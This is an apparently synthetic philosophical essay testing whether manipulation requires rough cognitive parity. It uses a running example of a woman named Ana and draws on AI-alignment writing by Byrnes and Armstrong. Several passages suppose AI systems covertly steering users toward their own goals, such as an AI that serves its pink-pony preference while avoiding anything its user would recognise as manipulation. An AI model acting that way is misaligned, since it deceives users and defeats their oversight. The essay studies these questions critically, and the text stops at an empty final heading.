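# Accounts of manipulation and the influencer's cognitive ability

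## Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels or chooses. People practised it long before they had the word. *An Elusive Concept* (Shlomo Cohen, 2025) traces the earliest English use in this sense to 1828, and finds that philosophers began writing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Almost anyone can give examples, but it is much harder to say what they have in common, and there are still several rival answers. Here, the influencer is the party exerting the influence, and the target is the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices the influencer means to change.

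Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, published in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in 2018 and revised in March 2026, gives examples of influence that might count as manipulation. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he will not use force. He could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will despise her, sulk until she gives in, or keep drawing her attention to whatever part of her plan frightens her most. He could also gaslight her, making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation. Some verdicts depend on the details. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, for example, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it.

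Cohen would add many gentler cases, such as a parent telling a small child that getting dressed quickly will show she is grown up.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two other kinds of influence. One is rational persuasion, in which the influencer gives the target reasons or evidence to weigh for herself. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes it as a case where "everything links up nicely" (quoted in Gerald Harrison's *Manipulation* (2015), a review of the essay collection of the same name). The influencer believes that certain reasons support the action, the argument conveys those reasons, and the target acts on them. Gorin thinks that manipulation lacks one of these links.

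In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a father using a guilt trip to press his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. The father says that he raised the child for all those years, that it wasn't always fun, and that nobody knows how long he has left. All of this may be true, and the last point is a decent reason to go. But the speech works mainly through guilt, which the child could feel just as strongly if the reasons for the trip were poor. Gaslighting goes further because it damages the target's trust in the judgement she needs to weigh reasons.

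Manipulation also differs from coercion, which is the use of force, or of threats so strong that no reasonable person could be expected to resist them. Coercion is "usually transparent and blunt", as Sunstein puts it. A robber who demands your money or your life needs you to understand the threat. Coerced people still technically have alternatives, such as paying a fine or going to jail, but we could not fairly ask them to take those alternatives. Tonya's position is different when Irving sulks, because she can put up with the sulking. Accordingly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's separate entry on coercion excludes, by stipulation, disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling.

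Noggle reports a medical example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King that covers persuasion, manipulation and coercion. A patient needs a drug but does not want it. The doctor could convince him or force him. She could also let him see that a refusal would upset her, so that he takes the drug, unconvinced but intimidated, for the sake of the relationship. He could still refuse, though it would be awkward. Faden and her colleagues count such in-between cases as manipulation. Their view suggests a scale of pressure, from none in rational persuasion to the most in coercion.

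The scale fits nagging and emotional blackmail well. It explains flattery poorly, and Iago's ruin of Othello even less well, because Iago applies no pressure. He plants suspicions and lets Othello conclude that his wife is unfaithful. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Cohen therefore adds deception to the usual two reference points, but even these three do not settle what manipulation is. Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) discusses Tom Sawyer, who gets out of whitewashing a fence by pretending to enjoy it, until his friends take over the job and even pay him for the chance. Nobody threatens them, and they know what the job involves, but they do not know that Tom's enthusiasm is a ploy. Greenspan concludes that manipulation shares features with both coercion and deception but does not fit fully into either category.

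Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is far too broad. People influence others without giving them reasons when they smile at a clerk or dress smartly for a job interview, yet Cohen observes that we would hardly ever call this manipulative. If manipulation is always wrong, the definition also implies that rational persuasion is the only decent way to influence someone, except where coercion is justified. Contrasting manipulation with persuasion and coercion therefore narrows down which influences might be manipulative but does not settle which ones are.

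*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) distinguishes psychological from situational manipulation. Both occur in a much-discussed case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith fools the police, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The admitting officer isn't fooled but has no way left to refuse, which Noggle calls situational manipulation, a term that also covers things like redrawing electoral districts. Most philosophical accounts concern psychological manipulation, where the question about cognitive ability arises most directly.

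### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Noggle's encyclopedia entry distinguishes two easily confused questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Explaining what is wrong with manipulation requires some idea of what it is, but a theory could answer the first question without answering the second. The identification question is the one that matters for comparing more and less able influencers.

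Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in the city and Irving, her interrogator, must find it, he seems justified in guilt-tripping her. On a common view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On another view, there is a presumption against manipulation that lapses in some settings, such as bluffing in games. Philosophers attribute the wrongness of manipulation to harm, to loss of autonomy, or to the manipulator's treating a person as a device to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right.

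Allen Wood rejects moralised definitions of manipulation, which make wrongness part of its meaning by defining it as wrongful influence, much as one might define murder as wrongful homicide. He argues that when we condemn an act, we ought to be able to point to some fact about it that gives a reason for condemning it. If "manipulative" simply means "wrongful", calling an act manipulative repeats the condemnation without supporting it. Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk (2022) illustrate the point with social media in *Online manipulation*. If someone asks what is morally troubling about these platforms, the reply that they can be manipulative sounds informative, but it would be much less so if wrongness were already part of the meaning. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he might have called security to drag the man out. We might well applaud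 the politician, which would be odd if manipulation were wrong by definition.

The opposing case starts from ordinary speech. "Manipulation" carries a disapproval that "influence" lacks, and Marcia Baron holds that a good theory has to explain this. Wood's objection allows for such an explanation because, as Noggle notes, it applies to definitions that include the whole moral verdict. A theorist can instead define manipulation by a feature we have separate reasons to dislike, such as deception, and use that feature to explain the disapproval. Sunstein does roughly this. He defines manipulation before judging it, and expects his definition to show why it is presumptively wrong.

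The neutral approach also helps when comparing influencers of different ability. We expect more care from a psychiatrist than from a child, and perhaps more from any very capable influencer than from an ordinary one. A moralised definition might therefore count a remark as manipulative when the abler speaker makes it, but not when the other does, merely because the abler speaker has heavier duties. The comparison would then reflect the speakers' duties and teach us nothing about manipulation.

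### The influence or the influencer's state of mind

Accounts also differ in where they locate manipulation, as Harrison's review shows by contrasting Wood with Baron. Wood explains both coercion and manipulation by their effects on the victim's freedom and rational capacities. For him, manipulation makes some options less attractive without quite removing them. On this view, manipulation needs no manipulator, because it doesn't matter whether an agent or a circumstance has influenced the victim's choices, just as a fallen tree can pin someone to the ground as firmly as a person can.

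Baron focuses on the manipulator. On this account, manipulation requires an intention, but the intention need not be conscious or be an intention to manipulate. It is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. Harrison objects that Wood's approach leaves something out. A barking dog that makes me cross the road may reduce my freedom exactly as much as a person who threatens me, but only the person has wronged me or diminished my dignity. The objection has some force, although it bears more directly on when influence wrongs someone than on what manipulation is, and a defender of Wood could separate those questions. Scott Anderson finds the same division among theories of coercion in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. He treats it as independent of the choice between moralised and neutral definitions, so a theorist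 can combine positions on the two in any way.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives the most developed defence of judging manipulation by the influencer's state of mind. It compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. An influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move a lever away from the setting the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. The same technique can therefore be manipulative or not, depending on the influencer's aim. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker wants the listener to feel as much sorrow as the speaker thinks the facts deserve, but manipulation if the speaker wants the listener to feel more.

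Noggle models manipulation on lying. Someone who asserts what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true, and similarly someone who tries to lead another astray has acted manipulatively even if he is wrong about what counts as astray. One advantage is that people can always tell whether they are manipulating, so they can follow a rule against it. A drawback is that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fear is warranted. Noggle accepts this and says we should condemn the man for his racism instead.

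Michael Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* also focuses on the influencer but doesn't require an intention to mislead. In his view, a manipulator is negligent, choosing a method without caring whether it will reveal reasons to the target. Klenk's test case, adapted from Gorin, is a politician who wins over environmentally minded voters with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it herself. The voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion. If she has manipulated them, as Klenk and Gorin believe, we can only tell from her reasons for using the arguments, not from the arguments or their effect on the voters. One may doubt this verdict and think she is only a hypocrite with good arguments, but either answer requires a view on whether an influencer's reasons alone can make influence manipulative.

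### The main accounts, and why ability might matter

The families of account cut across this division to some extent. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Others, notably Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Another family defines it as influence that uses non-rational means, or that fails to track reasons, meaning it would stay the same even if the actual reasons for or against the choice were different. Trickery accounts, such as Noggle's, describe manipulation as leading someone into a mental state that violates the norms for states of its kind, such as a false belief or groundless guilt. Rudinow and others understand it at least partly as playing on a person's weakness. Some philosophers, including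 Cohen, think that no strict definition will cover all cases and that we recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples.

None of these one-line versions mentions how clever the influencer is, so why should it matter?

An influencer's cognitive ability matters to manipulation most obviously because it makes influence more effective. Jongepier and Klenk observe that the better someone knows us, the more their advice and warnings affect us, because they can adapt what they say to suit us. Both a gaslighter and a friend who recommends the right record depend on such knowledge, so greater ability strengthens honest influence as well as manipulation. The gap in ability between influencer and target may also matter. Noggle points out that on a trickery account, less sophisticated people are easier to manipulate. A more able influencer widens the gap just as a less able target does.

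A more able influencer can foresee more of a remark's effects, and on accounts like Baron's or Noggle's this could affect what the influencer intends or recklessly ignores. AI systems have made the role of the influencer's mind an urgent question. Noggle thinks it more than plausible that such systems, when told to influence people, will find methods that we would call manipulation if a human used them. It is unclear whether these systems have the intentions that some accounts require.

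An account of manipulation is ability-dependent if its verdict can change when only the influencer's ability changes. The fixed-message test checks for this. Suppose Irving tells Tonya, truthfully, that her friends will think less of her if she goes ahead, and she changes her mind. The test is whether the account's verdict could change if the same remark, with the same effect, came from someone who shared Irving's wish but could predict her reaction almost perfectly. The high-ability test is harsher. It considers an influencer far more able than the target and checks whether the account can still separate manipulative influence from the legitimate kind. If it cannot, the account collapses, and either everything the influencer does counts as manipulation or nothing does. According to the parity argument, such collapse is to be expected, because "manipulation" marks off a distinct kind of influence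 only between minds of roughly similar power.

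## The argument that manipulation requires rough cognitive parity

The parity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. "Manipulation" has content only by contrast with legitimate influence, such as honest advice or explanation.
2. The contrast relies on the influencer being unable to foresee the target's response and select it.
3. An influencer far more able than the target can do both.
4. Therefore, when such an influencer addresses the target, either everything it says is manipulation or nothing is.

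The conclusion has two halves because the premises don't settle what follows when the contrast fails. If manipulation is just steering someone to a foreseen response, the abler influencer manipulates even when reading out a train timetable. If the word "manipulation" only ever marked one side of the contrast, it no longer applies to anything. Either way, we can no longer criticise one of the influencer's remarks as manipulative while accepting another.

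Suppose Ana is weighing a job abroad and receives a message saying that the job is a good one, that the contract runs for three years, that the journey home takes a full day, and that her father's health is getting worse. All four statements are true. Ana stays. Now imagine three possible senders who each want her to stay and send exactly these words, and who differ only in how well they can predict her answer. Asked beforehand whether the message would keep her at home, the first would be right 55 times in 100, barely better than chance, the second 75 times, and the third 99 times. The first sender can easily be seen as making a case and hoping it persuades her. According to the parity argument, the third is doing something else, although Ana reads the same words and makes the same choice.

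Few people would deny that the word "manipulation" must exclude some forms of power. Noggle calls manipulation a form of power, and the word would not be useful if it covered every form. It is much less obvious that the distinction between manipulation and other forms of power depends on what the influencer can foresee, and most of the dispute is about that.

### Prediction and free will

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the fullest case for a link between manipulation and unpredictability in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, though he never mentions parity. Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, and he was looking for a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into a system's motives. An AI that helps people reach their goals might also change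 those goals, and Byrnes wanted to distinguish doing so through good advice from doing so through manipulation. He came to think that the everyday distinction is incoherent.

Byrnes's explanation starts from surprise. People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, so that a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. He thinks we do the same with surprise, so that animals and people who surprise us seem unpredictable by nature, however much we might learn about them. When the details of someone's behaviour surprise us but the outcome doesn't, we say that she wants the outcome. For example, an onlooker can't predict each movement of a coffee drinker's hand, but knows that the cup will reach her mouth. We apply the same picture to ourselves, and so imagine a self whose choices have no earlier cause.

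Byrnes thinks this imagined self is the free will that ordinary talk of manipulation assumes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we see her as his instrument and attribute the press to his will instead of hers.

Prediction threatens this picture. A complete explanation of why someone chose as she did feels as if it leaves no room for free will, and a partial explanation seems to remove some of it, "in proportion to how confident those predictions are". Byrnes gives the example of hunger. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and knowing this may make him feel slightly puppeteered by it. In Ana's case, the 55 percent sender would leave her free will almost intact, while the 99 percent sender would leave very little of it.

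Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" are often the good and bad names for the same thing, much as "firm" and "obstinate" can describe the same trait. People who become skilled at changing what others want mostly use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership. He points out that the title of the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". He thinks this fits with the point about free will, because we tend to regard the motives we like as our own and the ones we dislike as urges acting on us. The approval has to come before the influence, though, because someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed will be happy with the result.

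Byrnes concludes that "the better you're able to model someone, the less coherent is the idea" that you are or aren't manipulating them. People's decisions and even their deepest desires depend on their biology and surroundings, which others can change. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether she is letting the rocks express themselves, and Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI systems to see humans in a similar way. Such a system might still want not to manipulate anyone, but he thinks this desire would constrain it very little, because it could steer people to serve its other goals and regard this as helpful advice.

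This supports the parity argument less directly than it seems. Byrnes is concerned with how well the influencer can model the target, which is different from how much cleverer the influencer is. A husband of forty years may foresee his wife's answer better than a brilliant stranger could. If good prediction undermines the contrast between counsel and manipulation, it does so gradually, and within marriages too, so there is no special boundary at the point where parity ends.

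A decision having causes is also different from someone knowing those causes. The same sentences, the same father and the same affection for him cause Ana's decision whichever sender writes to her. If the existence of these causes undermines her agency, it does so even when the 55 percent sender writes, and the sender's ability is irrelevant. If the sender's knowledge undermines it, someone needs to explain how a fact about the sender's forecasts changes what happened to Ana. Byrnes relies mainly on the existence of causes. On that view, the everyday concept was always confused, and a very able influencer only makes the confusion harder to ignore.

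One of the alternatives Byrnes considers suggests a further reply. The researcher Abram Demski has proposed that something is an agent, relative to an observer, when the observer can predict its ends but not the means it will use. Byrnes compares this to temperature, a respectable concept that we need because we can't follow every particle in a gas. He rejects the proposal for his purposes because a person whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would still count as an agent if they pursued paperclips cleverly. But the comparison is still useful, because a gas has a temperature even when an observer can follow every particle and no longer needs the concept. Similarly, a superb predictor might have no use for "manipulation" when planning what to tell Ana, while Ana's friends could still use it to describe what the predictor did. Byrnes's strong case that an AI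 might not be guided by the concept therefore doesn't show that the concept wouldn't apply to the AI.

### Explaining and manipulating

One definition that Byrnes takes more seriously than most is that an influencer gives honest counsel when it informs people without aiming at any particular conclusion. He agrees that this matches our intuitions well, but thinks it rules out too much. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a speaker has to care whether the listener ends up understanding it, notice where she is confused, and look for a better way of putting it, which is already a kind of steering.

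Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point some years earlier in *How much can value learning be disentangled*. He imagines wanting, with entirely good intentions, to tell you something important. Especially if he is more intelligent than you, he will simplify, leave out details (some of them arguably relevant), stress whatever helps you understand, and play down whatever would confuse you. A smart manipulator would do the same. Requiring the truth doesn't help much, because a speaker can manipulate people with only true statements, or even with the whole truth, by choosing the order. Ana's message is an example if her father comes last because she will dwell on the last sentence.

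For Armstrong, the only remaining difference is whether the listener understands the situation better at the end. That is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is close to what we were trying to prevent. He concludes that manipulation and explanation lie on a spectrum with no boundary between them. This is weaker than the parity argument's conclusion, because he still thinks extreme manipulation differs from explanation. He suggests banning certain practices and giving AI systems values close to ours, so that they have less reason to manipulate.

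A commenter asked whether Armstrong's view implies that a teacher who wants her students to understand is a manipulator, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that we have to draw on our own values to judge who is right. This seems a fair answer about contested subjects, but it is less convincing about long division. Hardly anyone suspects manipulation there, even though the teacher knows far more than the pupil and can foresee most of the mistakes.

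Armstrong wrote the post in answer to a question from David Krueger, who had argued in *Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment* (2018) that safety researchers should learn from philosophers' work on concepts like these. Krueger thinks a human concept may have a simple core or a complicated one, may be several concepts under one name (as "number" covers both counting and ordering), or may just be the product of confused thinking. He replied to Armstrong that he found it only plausible that a specification of manipulation exists, and that it might also be too complex to grasp or might not exist. In his view, Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts fail, and it is very hard to show that no attempt could succeed.

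Krueger also doubted that better understanding is enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose you can choose repeatedly between two gambles. You expect the first to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. You are too optimistic about both, but you rank them correctly, so you choose the second. Then someone shows you a long run of true results from the second gamble, and you learn that it pays about 2/3. You still expect the first to pay 1, so you switch to it and get about 1/6 less on average each time you play. Your beliefs have become more accurate, but they now lead you to a worse choice. Krueger would call this manipulation if the person showing you the results did it on purpose.

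The example counts against Armstrong's criterion but not against the concept of manipulation. We can say exactly what went wrong without supposing that the informant is a genius or that you have an uncaused will. The informant only needs to know what you expect from the two gambles. Someone no more able than you could know that, and a much abler informant who showed you results from both gambles wouldn't be doing the same thing.

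### Manipulation without free will

A commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar point more directly, using an example with two parties, A and H, who each have preferences. A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. This seems to describe manipulation, or at least the deceptive sort, without referring to free will.

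Byrnes answered that even if an example doesn't mention free will, we have thought in those terms all our lives and the associations remain. He also thought the example drew on ideas he had already discussed, namely that A is steering what H will want and that an observer who sympathises with H would dislike the exchange. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and argued that describing people by their beliefs and preferences isn't mistaken just because it leaves out lower-level detail. Most descriptions of complicated systems do the same. Byrnes then explained that he had meant the discussion of free will to make readers take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no good definition. He thinks we can be confident that socks exist without defining "sock" mathematically, but that we shouldn't be so confident about manipulation.

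The commenter has the stronger argument about lies. A false belief is false however well the speaker predicted it, so if the 99 percent sender invents an illness for Ana's father, we can distinguish this from telling her the truth. This refutes the claim that a very able influencer's remarks must all fall into one category. The argument is weaker for the message Ana actually received, in which every sentence is true. Whether true sentences can add up to a "partial truth" depends on what Ana should have believed and, for some accounts, on what she really wanted, which may not have been settled.

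Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes accepts that a muddled everyday concept can sit beside a well-defined one that captures many of its connotations, and he thinks it pointless to argue about whether the first is "really" the second. This leaves much room for the philosophical accounts of manipulation, since most of their defenders wouldn't mind replacing a confused idea with a nearby clear one. Byrnes mentions a candidate definition, on which an influencer manipulates people by pushing them away from what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and counsels them by pushing them towards it. He is unsure whether such reflection has a definite result. If it does, the influencer's ability makes no difference to whether a message pushes people towards that result or away from it.

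Another commenter argued that a sound notion of non-manipulation must exist, because any general intelligence would need one. Such a mind probably solves a hard problem by splitting it into smaller ones and running a copy of the same general process on each. If one copy could rewrite another's aims to suit its own task, the mind would never get anything done, so the copies must leave one another's aims alone. Other commenters doubted that minds work like this, and pointed out that people get so caught up in a subtask that they forget what it was for. Even if the commenter is right, this does little to refute the parity argument, because copies of one process are equals, and the parity argument allows for manipulation between equals.

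### Existing gaps in ability

People already talk about manipulation between minds of unequal ability. They say that a child manipulates her parents when she cries only in front of the one who gives in, that parents manipulate small children, and that unscrupulous carers manipulate people with dementia. If manipulation required rough cognitive parity, much of this talk would be mistaken.

These examples don't all count equally against the argument. Prisoners have less power than guards but needn't be less clever, so that case tells us little about cognitive ability. The child who manipulates her parents is less able than they are, which shows that manipulation doesn't require equal ability. But the parity argument is about influencers who can foresee and select a response, and the best test of it is a parent with a small child. A father may know almost for certain that his four-year-old will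 give back a toy if he says that Grandma will cry, and that she will step away from the stove if he says that it is hot. He foresees both responses and chooses his words to produce them. The remark about Grandma still looks manipulative, at least if Grandma wouldn't cry, but the remark about the stove doesn't.

A defender of the parity argument can reply that these gaps are small. Parents can predict their children in a few familiar situations, but their children often surprise them in others. Parents were also children once, and they have the same kinds of fears and attachments as their children. The gap would be much larger for an influencer that could nearly always predict how someone would respond to a sentence.

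This reply is fair, since examples from ordinary life can't show how a concept will behave far outside it. But it weakens the argument. The claim was that the contrast between manipulation and legitimate influence depends on the influencer's being unable to foresee the response. If the contrast survives good foresight in ordinary cases, it depends at least partly on something else, and we would need a reason to expect that to disappear as foresight improves further. Byrnes's version, in which the contrast fades gradually, suggests that manipulation should be harder to distinguish from guidance when a parent speaks to a toddler than when two friends talk, and there is little sign of that.

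This ordinary usage may not be shared across cultures. Jongepier and Klenk warn that philosophers' intuitions about manipulation may reflect the Western, educated and wealthy societies that most philosophers come from. Surveys could collect a wider range of intuitions, but they may be a poor guide if manipulation is a technical concept that takes expertise to grasp. The caution applies to both sides, because Byrnes thinks the intuitions about free will he describes belong mainly to Western culture. If people with quite different ideas about the self also distinguish advice from manipulation, that would count against his explanation.

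### Two tests

The fixed-message test and the high-ability test tend to run together in these arguments, and Ana's case can separate them.

The three senders are an instance of the fixed-message test. An ability-dependent account fails the test because it gives different verdicts on them. That isn't necessarily a defect, because the 99 percent sender may be doing something that the 55 percent sender isn't.

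In the high-ability test, the far more capable influencer can also choose any message. Collapse is a much more serious failing, and it is the one the parity argument predicts.

The freedom to choose matters because accurate prediction helps a sender more when there are several messages to choose from. Suppose only one of ten possible messages would keep Ana at home. Each sender predicts her reaction to each message, with the accuracy given earlier and with independent errors, and then sends one picked at random from those expected to work (or from all ten, if none is). The 55 percent sender picks the right message about 12 percent of the time, hardly better than picking blindly. The 75 percent sender picks it about 28 percent of the time, and the 99 percent sender about 95 percent. The fixed-message test removes the advantage of choosing well by making everyone send the same message.

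An account can fail the fixed-message test and pass the high-ability test. One example is the view that a sender manipulates Ana by sending a message that the sender expects to mislead her. Suppose that, after reading about her father, Ana believes that he can't manage without her, when in fact a neighbour looks in every day. The 99 percent sender predicts her so well partly by foreseeing that belief, while the 55 percent sender has no idea that she will form it. On this view only the first sender manipulates her, so the verdict depends on ability and the account fails the fixed-message test. It passes the high-ability test because, however able the influencer, leaving Ana with the false belief still differs from adding a sentence about the neighbour.

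The opposite combination is possible too. Some of Byrnes's commenters discussed an AI with a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies. Its user has told it not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report anything she might object to. One commenter thought these instructions would be enough, because an honest AI would admit to presenting ponies in a flattering light and she could tell it to stop. Another expected the AI to search for whatever would bring about the most ponies without ever seeming manipulative to her. She would see nothing wrong at the time, but would be appalled if she could look at the whole process from outside.

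Now suppose we define manipulation as whatever the target would recognise as manipulation when she reads the message. If Ana judges the four sentences without knowing who sent them, her verdict is the same for all three senders, so the account passes the fixed-message test. But it fails the high-ability test, because an influencer able enough to avoid everything she would recognise could steer her anywhere without any of it counting as manipulation.

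### Three ways ability can matter

An influencer's ability might matter because it is part of the definition of manipulation. Someone could hold that manipulation requires a decisive advantage in insight over the target, or, following Byrnes's description of our intuitions, that Ana loses agency in proportion to how well the sender can predict her. Then the 99 percent sender manipulates her more than the 55 percent sender does, simply because the percentage is higher.

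Alternatively, ability might matter because it changes what the influencer believes or intends. The sender who knows that Ana will overestimate her father's need has a belief that the other sender lacks, and accounts based on the influencer's state of mind can include this difference without mentioning ability. A less able sender who learned the same fact from Ana's sister would get the same verdict, and a very able one who hadn't thought about it might not. Whether merely foreseeing that a message will work is enough for manipulation is a separate question.

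Finally, greater ability might only make manipulation more frequent or more effective. If an account considers only the message and its effect on Ana, all three senders get the same verdict. The most capable sender would still be the most dangerous, because they would find the message that works 95 percent of the time.

The parity argument works only if ability matters in the first way, or at least if foresight is so closely tied to manipulation that no influencer could have one without the other. Evidence that some AI system persuades people better than humans do would show only that ability matters in the last way. Armstrong's observation that a more intelligent speaker has more to simplify and leave out shows little more than that.

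## Foresight, intention and control

A commenter on LessWrong argued that someone who can reliably predict your actions "cannot help but manipulate you", because even giving you information will influence you in a way that person already knows. The discussion concerned an AI whose findings call for drastic action, and whose listeners understand the findings without feeling moved to act. If the AI knows that slides will get a different response from plain text, the commenter thought, choosing slides is manipulation, even if everything on them is true.

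The blog essay *manipulation as withholding* (2016) considers someone whose responses you can predict very accurately, and suggests that professional philosophers have largely avoided this case. Once you know a person that well, whatever you do or fail to do determines the ends they move towards, so a speaker with this knowledge couldn't avoid influencing them by staying silent.

If the commenter is right, the parity argument needs little else, because a very able influencer foresees the effect of every remark and every silence, and so everything it does would be manipulation. But the claim is appealing partly because "manipulate" also has a neutral sense. Scientists manipulate variables and pilots manipulate the controls of a plane, which just means that they change these things in a way they understand. Someone who tells a neighbour that the shop is shut manipulates him in this sense, but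 it takes a further argument to show that she is doing what Irving does when he sulks until Tonya gives in.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

Writers on nudges have faced a similar problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone deliberately adds to a decision so that people choose better. For example, a surgeon who says that 90 percent of patients survive an operation may get more people to agree to it than one who says that 10 percent die. Some defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or at least give one first, and that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. They ask why, if every way of presenting a choice steers people in some direction, it would be manipulative to pick the direction on purpose.

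These defenders and the LessWrong commenter both start from the fact that some influence is unavoidable. The defenders conclude that deliberate framing isn't manipulative, while the commenter concludes that all foreseen influence is manipulative. These are roughly the two outcomes the parity argument predicts, and the same reply works against both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump or make every other bump on the journey deliberate.

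Better foresight doesn't obviously change this. Suppose Jones can work out exactly whom he will jostle wherever he stands, and that standing nearest his exit will make the rival miss his interview. If he stands there only because it is near the exit, he lets something bad happen that he could have prevented, and the rival can fairly resent it. But he hasn't used the crowd to get rid of a competitor. Foresight makes an influencer responsible for more, which is a good reason to take the 2016 essay's question about obligations seriously, but it doesn't make every foreseen effect manipulation.

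Another approach is to choose a neutral option and treat departures from it as suspect. The AI researcher Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for changing people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. He concedes that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a related difficulty with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Measuring what a recommender has changed requires a comparison with its absence, which could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's system or no platform at all. We can see what Jones did without settling such questions.

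Other researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that, on this view, a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would be manipulative. To be useful, such a system has to aim at changing what students believe, and a student might ask for this influence.

### What the influencer has to have in mind

Jones shoves his rival to make him late, and he knows he is doing so. Marcia Baron's condition is much easier to meet because it requires only that the influencer recklessly pursue an aim, perhaps an unconscious one.

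But it is hard to call a very able sender reckless. A reckless person takes a chance on how things will turn out. A sender who can predict Ana's answer 99 times in 100 takes almost no chance, and may know that guilt will keep her at home. It would be odd if the sender escaped the charge by knowing too much, so we should probably read Baron's condition as requiring at least recklessness. On that reading, an able sender can't plead ignorance of how the message works. Ability also makes it easier to find a message that doesn't rely on guilt.

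Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. A philosopher who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But that philosopher will also have trouble explaining small children, who sometimes seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans, and people who manipulate others out of habit.

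If Manne is right about Joan, manipulation doesn't require conscious foresight, since Joan needn't have predicted how her relatives would feel. She may still keep giving partly because the gifts make them feel guilty, even though she would sincerely deny it.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson give an account of manipulation without intention, which they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* On their account, manipulative behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must partly explain why the behaviour occurs. Their example is Instagram's recommendation algorithm. By contrast, a man whose naturally mournful face makes people give in to him doesn't manipulate them just by having it, because he would look the same if nobody gave in. Klenk makes a similar point in Cardiff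 University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, arguing that an influence can be non-accidental because of its function even if nobody intended it.

This suits systems that find effective influences by trial and error. An algorithm might try out different notifications and layouts and keep whichever ones sell more products, without anyone planning the result. If some of them work by bypassing people's reasoning, and the algorithm kept them because they work, they meet both conditions. Noggle lists other possible responses. One is that an algorithm without intentions can't manipulate anyone. Another, from Sven Nyholm, is that its influence is only "manipulation-like". A further option is to trace the manipulation back to a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The system's ability would then matter mainly because a careful designer should have allowed for it.

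Carroll and colleagues also try to describe manipulation by AI systems without settling whether such systems have minds. They offer four dimensions rather than a single definition: whether training gives the system an incentive to change people, whether the system intends the change, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them. By "intent" they mean only that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They include intent because a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. For example, a system trying things out during training might send a harmful, covert message once and never use it again.

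A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one whose outputs barely affect people gains little by trying. Greater ability therefore makes manipulation more likely, but it isn't part of the definition of manipulation. More recent research on chatbots also defines manipulation by its aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. A system that predicts people poorly could still meet this definition.

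### Three senders and one message

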